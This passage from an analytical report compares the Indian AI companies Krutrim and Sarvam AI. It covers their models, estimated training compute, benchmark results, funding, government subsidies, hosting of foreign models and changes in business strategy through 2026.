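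Mistral-NeMo, a free model from the French company Mistral and Nvidia, beat Krutrim-1 on all three of these Indic tests, although it was not built specifically for India. NeMo is larger and came out later, and Krutrim-1 was better at translation. But a company that had waited half a year and downloaded NeMo would have had a better model for most purposes.

Krutrim-1 also gave made-up answers to about a third of factual questions before the team connected it to web search. With search and some extra training, it reached 79% accuracy on questions from real users, level with two leading search assistants that Kallappa and colleagues don't name. Most of that improvement came from engineering around the model, which the team could have done with somebody else's model.

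### Whether Krutrim-2 was an Indian model

Krutrim released its second model, Krutrim-2, in February 2025. It has 12 billion parameters, handles 22 Indian languages and can take in 128,000 tokens at once, against 4,096 for the first. Krutrim describes it as "built on the Mistral-NeMo architecture", which doesn't establish whether the company trained it from scratch. An architecture is only the plan of a model, such as its number of layers, and anyone may copy it and train new parameters. If Krutrim started from NeMo's parameters instead, Krutrim-2 would be a further-trained French-American model.

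Krutrim's report does not settle this, because it describes pre-training in several stages, which fits either reading. The schedule does not settle it either. The whole job took only two months, December 2024 and January 2025, but by the same arithmetic as before, training 12 billion parameters from scratch on two trillion tokens needs about 100,000 chip-hours, which 70 chips could complete in that time.

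Dhupar of Nvidia was less guarded in October 2024, writing in *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* that Krutrim was developing an Indic foundation model "using Mistral NeMo 12B". He described NeMo as an LLM rather than a design. Krutrim-2's vocabulary is also exactly the same size as NeMo's, which is odd for a company that had built its own tokenizer for Indian languages a year earlier. Krutrim-2 most likely started from NeMo's parameters, though only the company could confirm this.

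If so, the table above roughly compares two ways for one firm to build a model. Krutrim trained Krutrim-1 from scratch, and made Krutrim-2 by further training a foreign model, NeMo. Krutrim-2 scored 0.25 higher than NeMo on sentiment and 0.22 higher on cause and effect, but slightly lower on English knowledge and mathematics. It translated into Indian languages about as well as GPT-4o, an achievement for a small model. The comparison favours Nilekani's method over Aggarwal's, though Krutrim had more experience and data by the time it built Krutrim-2.

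The results on culture, where Aggarwal's case was strongest, are harder to interpret. Krutrim built its own test, BharatBench, instead of translating one from English. On its questions about Indian cultural context, Krutrim-2 scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.89 and Google's Gemma 0.87. Even Krutrim-1 scored 0.86. The scores of these very different models are too close to show which one knows the most about India. Krutrim also says that people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated Krutrim-2 highest for Indian context. That is better evidence, although the company ran the comparison.

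Firstpost made the results sound even better, reporting near-perfect accuracy on Indic benchmarks and a score of 80% on a coding test. Krutrim-2 scored 95% on sentiment, which could be called near-perfect, but 55% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The coding score is the share of problems it solved at least once in ten tries.

Aggarwal was franker than either. When he released Krutrim-2, he wrote that Krutrim was "nowhere close to global benchmarks yet". Seven months earlier, he had forecast a ChatGPT-type model in about a year, and Krutrim-2 nearly matched the original ChatGPT. It scored somewhat below the 0.70 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3.5 on the general knowledge test, and above the 0.57 reported on the mathematics test. His forecast also included the 2025 frontier, and he was right that Krutrim was nowhere close to it.

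### Plans, hosting and an assistant

Aggarwal announced ₹2,000 crore (about $230 million) of new investment that month and promised ₹10,000 crore by the following year. A month later, Ola's chief information officer said the company was working with Lenovo on Krutrim 3, a 700-billion-parameter model, and on India's biggest supercomputer (CEO Insights India's *Ola's Krutrim, Lenovo Team Up to Create 700 Billion Parameter LLM Model*).

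The planned Krutrim 3 would have been a hundred times the size of Krutrim-1. Its cost would have depended on its design. If it used every parameter for every token, and the developers followed the usual guideline of 20 training tokens per parameter, the training run would have needed about 6×10²⁵ FLOP. At the same assumed speed and rent, that would have cost $160 million, most of the new investment. DeepSeek's model was about as large but used only a small part of its parameters for any one token, which kept the cost of its final run to $5.6 million. Krutrim could have paid for several such runs. It seems never to have released Krutrim 3.

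In the meantime, Krutrim sold access to other companies' models. It put DeepSeek-R1 on its Indian servers early in 2025 and added Meta's Llama 4 in April. Critics accused it of repackaging foreign work. That is an unfair description of the hosting, since Krutrim offered both models under their own names. The criticism is more justified for Krutrim-2, because the company was vague about what it had taken from Mistral.

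Krutrim's main consumer product was Kruti, an assistant that could book a cab or pay a bill. It came out in June 2025 and ran on Krutrim-2 and open-source technologies, according to Entrepreneur India's *Ola’s Krutrim Unveils AI Assistant ‘Kruti’ with Agentic Capabilities for Everyday Tasks*. Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* reports that Google Play showed over 100,000 downloads by 13 December. The store gives only thresholds, so the true number could have been several times higher. ChatGPT had more than 110 million users in India that September.

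Few developers took up Krutrim's models. Krutrim-2's page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers get open-weight models, recorded 364 downloads in one month, while popular models get millions. Researchers have used it, though. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test of how well models recognise false statements in Indian languages, evaluates Krutrim-2 as one of two Indic models.

### The end of the full stack

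Outlook Business reports that Krutrim's workforce shrank by almost a fifth between May and August 2025, when the company let more than 100 people go, and that about a dozen senior managers left that year. They included the head of engineering and a chip architect who had left Intel after more than twenty years to join Krutrim and stayed about a year. A large part of the chip team quit, and the chip fell behind schedule.

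Former staff blamed constant changes of direction. Engineers who had been collecting data and training models had to build a search engine like Perplexity's, which mostly requires skill in connecting existing models. Aggarwal wanted new features for the assistant within weeks, and had lost interest by the time the team finished them. A manager from the cloud business said that Aggarwal wanted in six months something similar to what Amazon's cloud had taken about 25 years to become. So many people had left that a developer could wait a month for access to one of the company's own software interfaces, which would take ten minutes elsewhere. Most of these accounts are anonymous and come from people who had reason to be angry, but the named departures and the job cuts support them.

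Krutrim still continued its research on training. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, November 2025) described 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in ten Indian languages, made at Krutrim. The researchers had several models write the text and checked by hand which one wrote each language best. Krutrim-2 was good enough for seven of the ten, alongside Gemma and Llama. They then trained a small, one-billion-parameter model from scratch and found that synthetic text worked nearly as well as real text.

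This closely follows Nilekani's approach, including the use of American models to write the data. About 70% of the tokens came from prompts built on English web pages, and another 10% were translations of English text. Manoj and colleagues chose some pages for their Indian content, so the result isn't only American knowledge in Indian languages. Aggarwal had wanted to move away from English sources, but his own researchers could not find enough other material.

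Around the same time, the company paused chip design and moved its money and staff to cloud services. It announced the change in May 2026, along with its first annual profit. Entrepreneur India called the change a significant shift from building its own language models and chips. Rediff reported revenue of about ₹300 crore for the year to March 2026, three times the year before, and a profit margin above 10%, which implies a profit of at least ₹30 crore. Krutrim said it no longer needed money from Aggarwal or outside investors.

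It is unclear how much of that revenue came from outside the Ola group. Outlook Business found around the turn of the year that the cloud had no significant external customers and that Ola companies supplied a large part of its income. In May, Krutrim said that more than 25 large enterprises had reserved most of its AI chips (Analytics Insight's *Krutrim Announces Strategic Pivot to AI Cloud Services* (2026)). Both can be true if those customers signed up early in 2026, but they would then have contributed little to the financial year that ended in March, and much of the ₹300 crore would have come from Ola companies. A profit based on Ola's own demand for computing power doesn't yet show that Krutrim can compete for other customers. Krutrim cut jobs again in August.

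Krutrim also described its cloud as built in-house and free of external dependencies, but its research lab advertises that the same infrastructure runs on Nvidia's GB200 machines. Krutrim has no chip of its own, so it depends on an American supplier for chips, which Aggarwal had considered strategically important.

### Capital, management or the aim

Lack of money, the usual explanation for all this, only partly explains Krutrim's record. The company raised no outside equity after the first $50 million, the ₹10,000 crore had not arrived by the start of 2026, and Aggarwal pledged part of his stake in Ola Electric to borrow for Krutrim. Staff noticed the shortage from early 2025. But it does not explain why the models were weak for their size, because the first one cost perhaps half a per cent of the $50 million, and Krutrim could have afforded to train a better small model many times over.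 The shortage is a better explanation at the scale of Krutrim 3, and better still for the whole stack, since chips, data centres, maps and an assistant all drew on the same funds.

Krutrim's shortage of funding was also partly a result of its failure to win users. People in the industry told Outlook Business that investors stayed away because none of its products had caught on. Kruti's low downloads were reason enough for an investor to decline, regardless of any wider problem with Indian venture capital.

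Poor management explains more of the details, such as the lost staff and the half-finished products. A senior Krutrim executive told Outlook Business that Aggarwal is good at raising resources and expanding fast, which suits a taxi business, but that an AI company competes with Google and OpenAI from its first day and has to stay with one product for years. This criticism applies to Aggarwal's plan as well as to him, because a company trying to build models, a cloud and chips quickly and all at once will keep moving people from one to another.

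Krutrim's record is fairly strong evidence against one startup trying to build the full stack with this much money. It is much weaker evidence about whether Indians would pay for a good Indian model, because Krutrim never offered them one that was clearly better than the free alternatives. We would expect low demand for a mediocre product whether or not there is a market for a good one. Testing whether that market exists would require a company that stuck to models and had steadier access to computing power.

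## Sarvam AI and the publicly supported route

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI in Bengaluru in mid-2023, and the company has concentrated on building models. It raised $41 million in December 2023, giving it about as much starting money as Krutrim, and since 2025 it has also had access to government-subsidised chips.

### The founders' case

Raghavan warned of a "digital colony" in a speech at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026. He said many people are proud that India is the largest user of ChatGPT (it is the second-largest), "but that is not a good thing". His reason, as quoted by Business Standard, was that "We are exporting data and importing intelligence."

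Raghavan made a better version of Aggarwal's data argument, based on what users type into a chatbot. It doesn't depend on Aggarwal's 20% figure, but it applies only to conversations that a company trains on.

He also agrees with Aggarwal that AI for India must be native to Indian languages, and has said that almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. But like Nilekani, he puts more weight on voice and low cost. Kumar has described the opportunity as building models that "understand our voices, read our documents" and cost little enough for any business or government office. Both companies use the phrase "full stack", but Sarvam's stack consists of computing infrastructure, models and products, and doesn't include chips of its own design.

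In September 2026, Kumar called this "year one of India building its own AI", according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). That description leaves out Krutrim's first model and Sarvam's earlier ones. He also wanted data centres that are not subject to the US Patriot Act, which applies Aggarwal's argument about control to a specific law.

### What the government offered

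India's IT ministry asked for proposals to build foundation models in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that the ministry received 67 proposals and lined up 19,000 chips, including 13,000 of Nvidia's H100s. In April it chose Sarvam to build a 70-billion-parameter model that could reason and speak. It then chose three more startups: Soket AI Labs for a model with 120 billion parameters, Gan.ai for one with 70 billion and Gnani.ai for one with 14 billion. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals.

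Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* gives the reported terms for Sarvam, which were 4,096 H100s for six months to train the model from scratch. That is

$$4{,}096 \times 24 \times 183 \approx 1.8\times10^{7}\ \text{chip-hours}.$$

At the speed assumed earlier for Krutrim, 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the chips could have done

$$1.8\times10^{7} \times 3{,}600 \times 4\times10^{14} \approx 2.6\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

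about 260 times the training compute of Krutrim's first model. This is a ceiling. Chips break down or wait between runs, and developers spend many hours on experiments.

A government figure for subsidised computing seems to contradict these terms, but it probably leaves out the model builders. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) puts the subsidised time for all 237 projects at 9.3 million chip-hours, half of what Sarvam alone was reportedly due. By October the government had committed ₹12.75 billion in computing subsidies, according to an analysis by ThePrint that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* Spread over 9.3 million hours, that is nearly ₹1,400 ($14) an hour, far more than it costs to rent a chip. Without the ₹10.58 billion for model builders, the subsidy is about ₹230 ($2.50) an hour, which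 is believable.

The government is to take 1–2% of Sarvam through convertible instruments tied to the subsidy, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Kumar describes the support as a 40% discount on computing costs. At an assumed rate of $4 an hour, the full allocation would cost $72 million, so the discount would be worth $29 million. A 2% stake was worth $30 million at Sarvam's June 2026 valuation. The two figures may be close by coincidence, but the government seems to be getting something in return for the subsidy.

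The Wadhwani Foundation opposed spending any public money on such models. It argued that they become "also-rans" within months, and that the state should instead pay for open datasets, shared chips and trials in rural areas. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that foundation models are a legitimate priority but object to how the government divided the money. Model builders got 83% of the subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, which in some cases came to as little as ₹18 each. Some concentration is unavoidable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips at once. But the government could have given this group five times as much by moving less than 4% of the builders' share to them.

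### The models

Sarvam had trained a small model from scratch before the government chose it, and it released a fine-tuned one soon afterwards. The main models since late 2024 are these:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Used per token | How Sarvam made it | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | 2024 | 2 billion | all | From scratch, 4 trillion tokens | – |
| Sarvam-M | 2025 | 23.6 billion | all | Further training of Mistral Small | 8 |
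| Sarvam 30B | 2026 | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | From scratch, 16 trillion tokens | 12 |
| Sarvam 105B | 2026 | 106 billion | about 10 billion | From scratch, 12 trillion tokens | 18 |

The scores are from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many companies and combines the results in one index. It describes both 2026 models as pre-trained from scratch, as does *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper by outside researchers about a Tamil model. So the doubt about Krutrim-2's training does not apply to these models.

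Sarvam launched the 30B and 105B at the India AI Impact Summit on 18 February 2026 (Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*) and released them for download on 6 March. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which means that, like DeepSeek's, they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb as before, the 105B needed about

$$6 \times (10\times10^{9}) \times (12\times10^{12}) = 7.2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

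or seven times Krutrim-1. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, which is what the government had announced, would have needed seven times more again for the same text.

The 30B model adds about 2.3×10²³ FLOP. Together the two runs come to less than 4% of the ceiling and would cost about $2.6 million at $4 an hour. Mixture-of-experts models use chips less efficiently, so the true share may be two or three times higher. Sarvam also needed chips for trial runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards good answers. Even so, either Sarvam received much less than the reported allocation or the final runs were a small part of its chip use.

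Krutrim had got better results from further training a foreign model than from training one from scratch. Sarvam's 30B, which was trained from scratch, scores higher than Sarvam-M, which was built on a foreign model, while using about a tenth as many parameters for each token. This shows that an Indian team can learn to train a model from scratch well, which was what Srinivas had argued for. It doesn't prove that training from scratch is better, because the 30B is also a later model, made with far more data and newer methods.

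### General tests

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* compares the 105B with three free models of similar size on 14 tests. The 105B came top on five. It scored 90.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which is a large improvement on the 63% Krutrim-2 scored a year earlier, and it uses slightly fewer parameters per token than Krutrim-2. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was available to download six months before the 105B, beat it on eight of the tests.

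The 105B was weakest at repairing real software, with 45%. GPT-OSS managed 50.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, 66.6%. Sarvam acknowledges that its larger rivals in the comparison belong to a previous generation. It set the 105B against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, but used the newer Gemini 3 to judge its own language test. The 105B was therefore a respectable model for its size and well short of the frontier in the month it came out. (The figures also need some care. The text credits the 30B with 88.3% on a mathematics contest, which is the 105B's score. The table has 80%.)

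A mid-sized model of this kind may still be worth having. Manabendra Saharia, who builds climate and terrain models at IIT Delhi, told Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that people think India must either compete at the frontier or give up and fine-tune other countries' models, which he called "a false choice". BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay that also has government funding, has taken the same middle path with Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters.

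### Indian languages

Sarvam's best results are in Indian languages, but they come from its own test. The company wrote 110 prompts in English, about half of them general chat and the rest science, mathematics and coding. It translated them into India's 22 scheduled languages, each in its own script and in the Latin letters people use in messages. Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. On average, the 105B model won 90% of its comparisons and the 30B won 89%.

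The Latin-script half improves on older tests, since many Indians type that way. Sarvam has published the prompts, so others can repeat the work. But a model may win many of these comparisons because its rival used the wrong script or wrote too much. The prompts are also translated from English, like those of most older tests.

Shaastra gives an example of what such a test would miss. The Ho people of Jharkhand cook the flowers of the amaltas tree, which they call *hari ba*. When someone asked an AI model for the recipe, it mistook the name for *hari bhari* and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. The data company Karya pays people to record this kind of knowledge, and Sarvam is among the groups that use such datasets, though Ho is not one of the 22 languages.

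Sarvam's tokenizer splits Indian words into fewer pieces than other open tokenizers, especially in smaller languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. This advantage doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. However, most of the Indian text used in training was in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Anthropic had also concentrated on ten.

Foreign developers are working on the same weakness. For the open models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used Google's Gemma to translate English documents into Indian languages, producing about 2.5 trillion tokens in twelve languages and another 327 billion in ten smaller ones. That is more than all of Krutrim-1's training data, and Nvidia, which also gave Sarvam technical help with the 105B, intends other developers to use it. Translated English will not teach a model about *hari ba*, but it may well be enough for fluent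 Odia. Sarvam's lead in language is therefore probably easier to copy than a lead in knowledge of India would be.

### Customers and money

Sarvam's usage figures are large but hard to reconcile. In July 2026 it reported 10 million requests a day from other companies' software, 35 million digitised pages, and voice agents in government programmes involving 17 million farmers (Ghosh, 2026, *Made In India AI Sarvam To Build 1-Trillion-Parameter Model*). Six weeks later Kumar spoke of 400 million such requests a day. Use is unlikely to have grown fortyfold in that time, so he was probably counting something else. The voice figures agree better. The 500,000 hours of audio a month reported in July equal 360 million minutes a year, and Kumar gave 350 million for the previous twelve months.

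Revenue is a more reliable measure. Sarvam took in ₹45.1 crore (about $4.8 million) in the year to March 2026, up from only ₹1.5 crore the year before. Its 2026 revenue was about a seventh of what Krutrim reported from its cloud business.

VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Sarvam raised $234 million, the first part of a planned $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. That was about 300 times its yearly revenue, so investors were paying for its prospects. The IT services company HCLTech led the round, paying $151 million for a 10.46% stake. HCLTech can also give Sarvam access to its clients around the world, which a venture fund could not.

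On 30 July Sarvam announced a model of one trillion parameters. Raghavan said in November that it would handle coding, cybersecurity and work on biological molecules, which small models cannot do, and that it was coming soon. Sarvam had not released it by early December. If it keeps the 105B's proportions, it will use about 94 billion parameters per token, and training it on the same 12 trillion tokens would take

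$$6 \times (94\times10^{9}) \times (12\times10^{12}) \approx 6.8\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is a quarter of the reported government allocation, or about $19 million at $4 an hour. Even if experiments and later training made it five times as expensive, Sarvam could pay for it with less than half of the June money. The model is much less certain to be close to the frontier, since the frontier companies will have improved their own models by then and the number of parameters is a poor measure of quality.

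### Selling Chinese models

On the day of Raghavan's speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that hosts several companies' models on chips in India. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists the 105B and Google's Gemma beside models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Many people online asked why a company that the state had supported to reduce dependence on foreign AI was selling access to foreign models.

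Kumar replied that building models takes a lot of capital and that selling tokens brings in revenue. Raghavan said private money had paid for all the chips behind the service. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said on 25 November that he saw no misuse of public support. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) quotes him as basing this partly on "what Sarvam has told us", so it was not the result of an audit. He added that government departments use open-weight models too, because the data then stays in the country.

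The service fits Raghavan's argument about data, since questions put to DeepSeek's model on an Indian server need never reach DeepSeek. An Indian host can still lose data like any other, and Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that sell prompts and answers from hosting companies for around $1,000 a terabyte.

It is harder to reconcile with his warning, that same day, about relying on foreign models. According to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), Sarvam was already processing over 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. Kumar puts India's total consumption at a few trillion a day, so a single Chinese model on Sarvam's servers may account for a tenth of it. The business is still small. At four cents per million tokens, the price Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* gives for the 105B, that volume would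 earn $18,000 a day, or $6.6 million a year.

Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models. This could bring customers to Sarvam, which already names defence as one of its main markets. These customers would be choosing Indian models for security, though, so their orders would not show that anyone else prefers Sarvam's 105B model to a free Chinese one.

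Sarvam is also seeking business abroad. In November it made Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, its president and chief business officer, and Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) presented the appointment as a turn towards global business. Foreign customers, such as a bank in Frankfurt, have little use for a model's skill in Odia. Sarvam can offer them what Kumar described in June, AI that a company owns and runs itself, but customers who want that may not mind whose model it is.

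### Krutrim and Sarvam side by side

| | Krutrim | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Indian models, cloud and chips | Models for Indian languages, voice and documents, and the services to run them |
| Investors' money | $50 million in 2024 | $41 million in 2023, $234 million in 2026 |
| Chips | Privately paid | Government-subsidised for training, privately paid for hosting |
| Largest known run from scratch | 10²³ FLOP | About 7×10²³ FLOP |
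| Best model | Krutrim-2, 12 billion parameters, probably built on a foreign model | Sarvam 105B, from scratch |
| Users | Over 100,000 downloads of its assistant; 25 large cloud customers | 10 million requests a day in July 2026, by its own count |
| Revenue to March 2026 | About ₹300 crore | ₹45.1 crore |
| December 2026 | Cloud company | Builds models, hosts Chinese ones, plans a trillion parameters |

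Sarvam has clearly built better models than Krutrim, but it is hard to tell how much public support contributed. Krutrim trained its first model in 2023, and by the time Sarvam trained its 105B model, DeepSeek and others had published many of the methods Sarvam used. Sarvam's founders also had experience from AI4Bharat, a research group for Indian-language AI, and unlike Krutrim, they did not try to design chips or build a taxi-booking assistant at the same time. The final training run for the 105B would have cost about $2 million at market rent, which Krutrim could have paid. The subsidy may have mattered more for the earlier experiments, but nobody has published how many chip-hours those took. Soket and Gan.ai, which the government chose in the same year to build models of similar size, would be better comparisons for judging what the public chips achieved.
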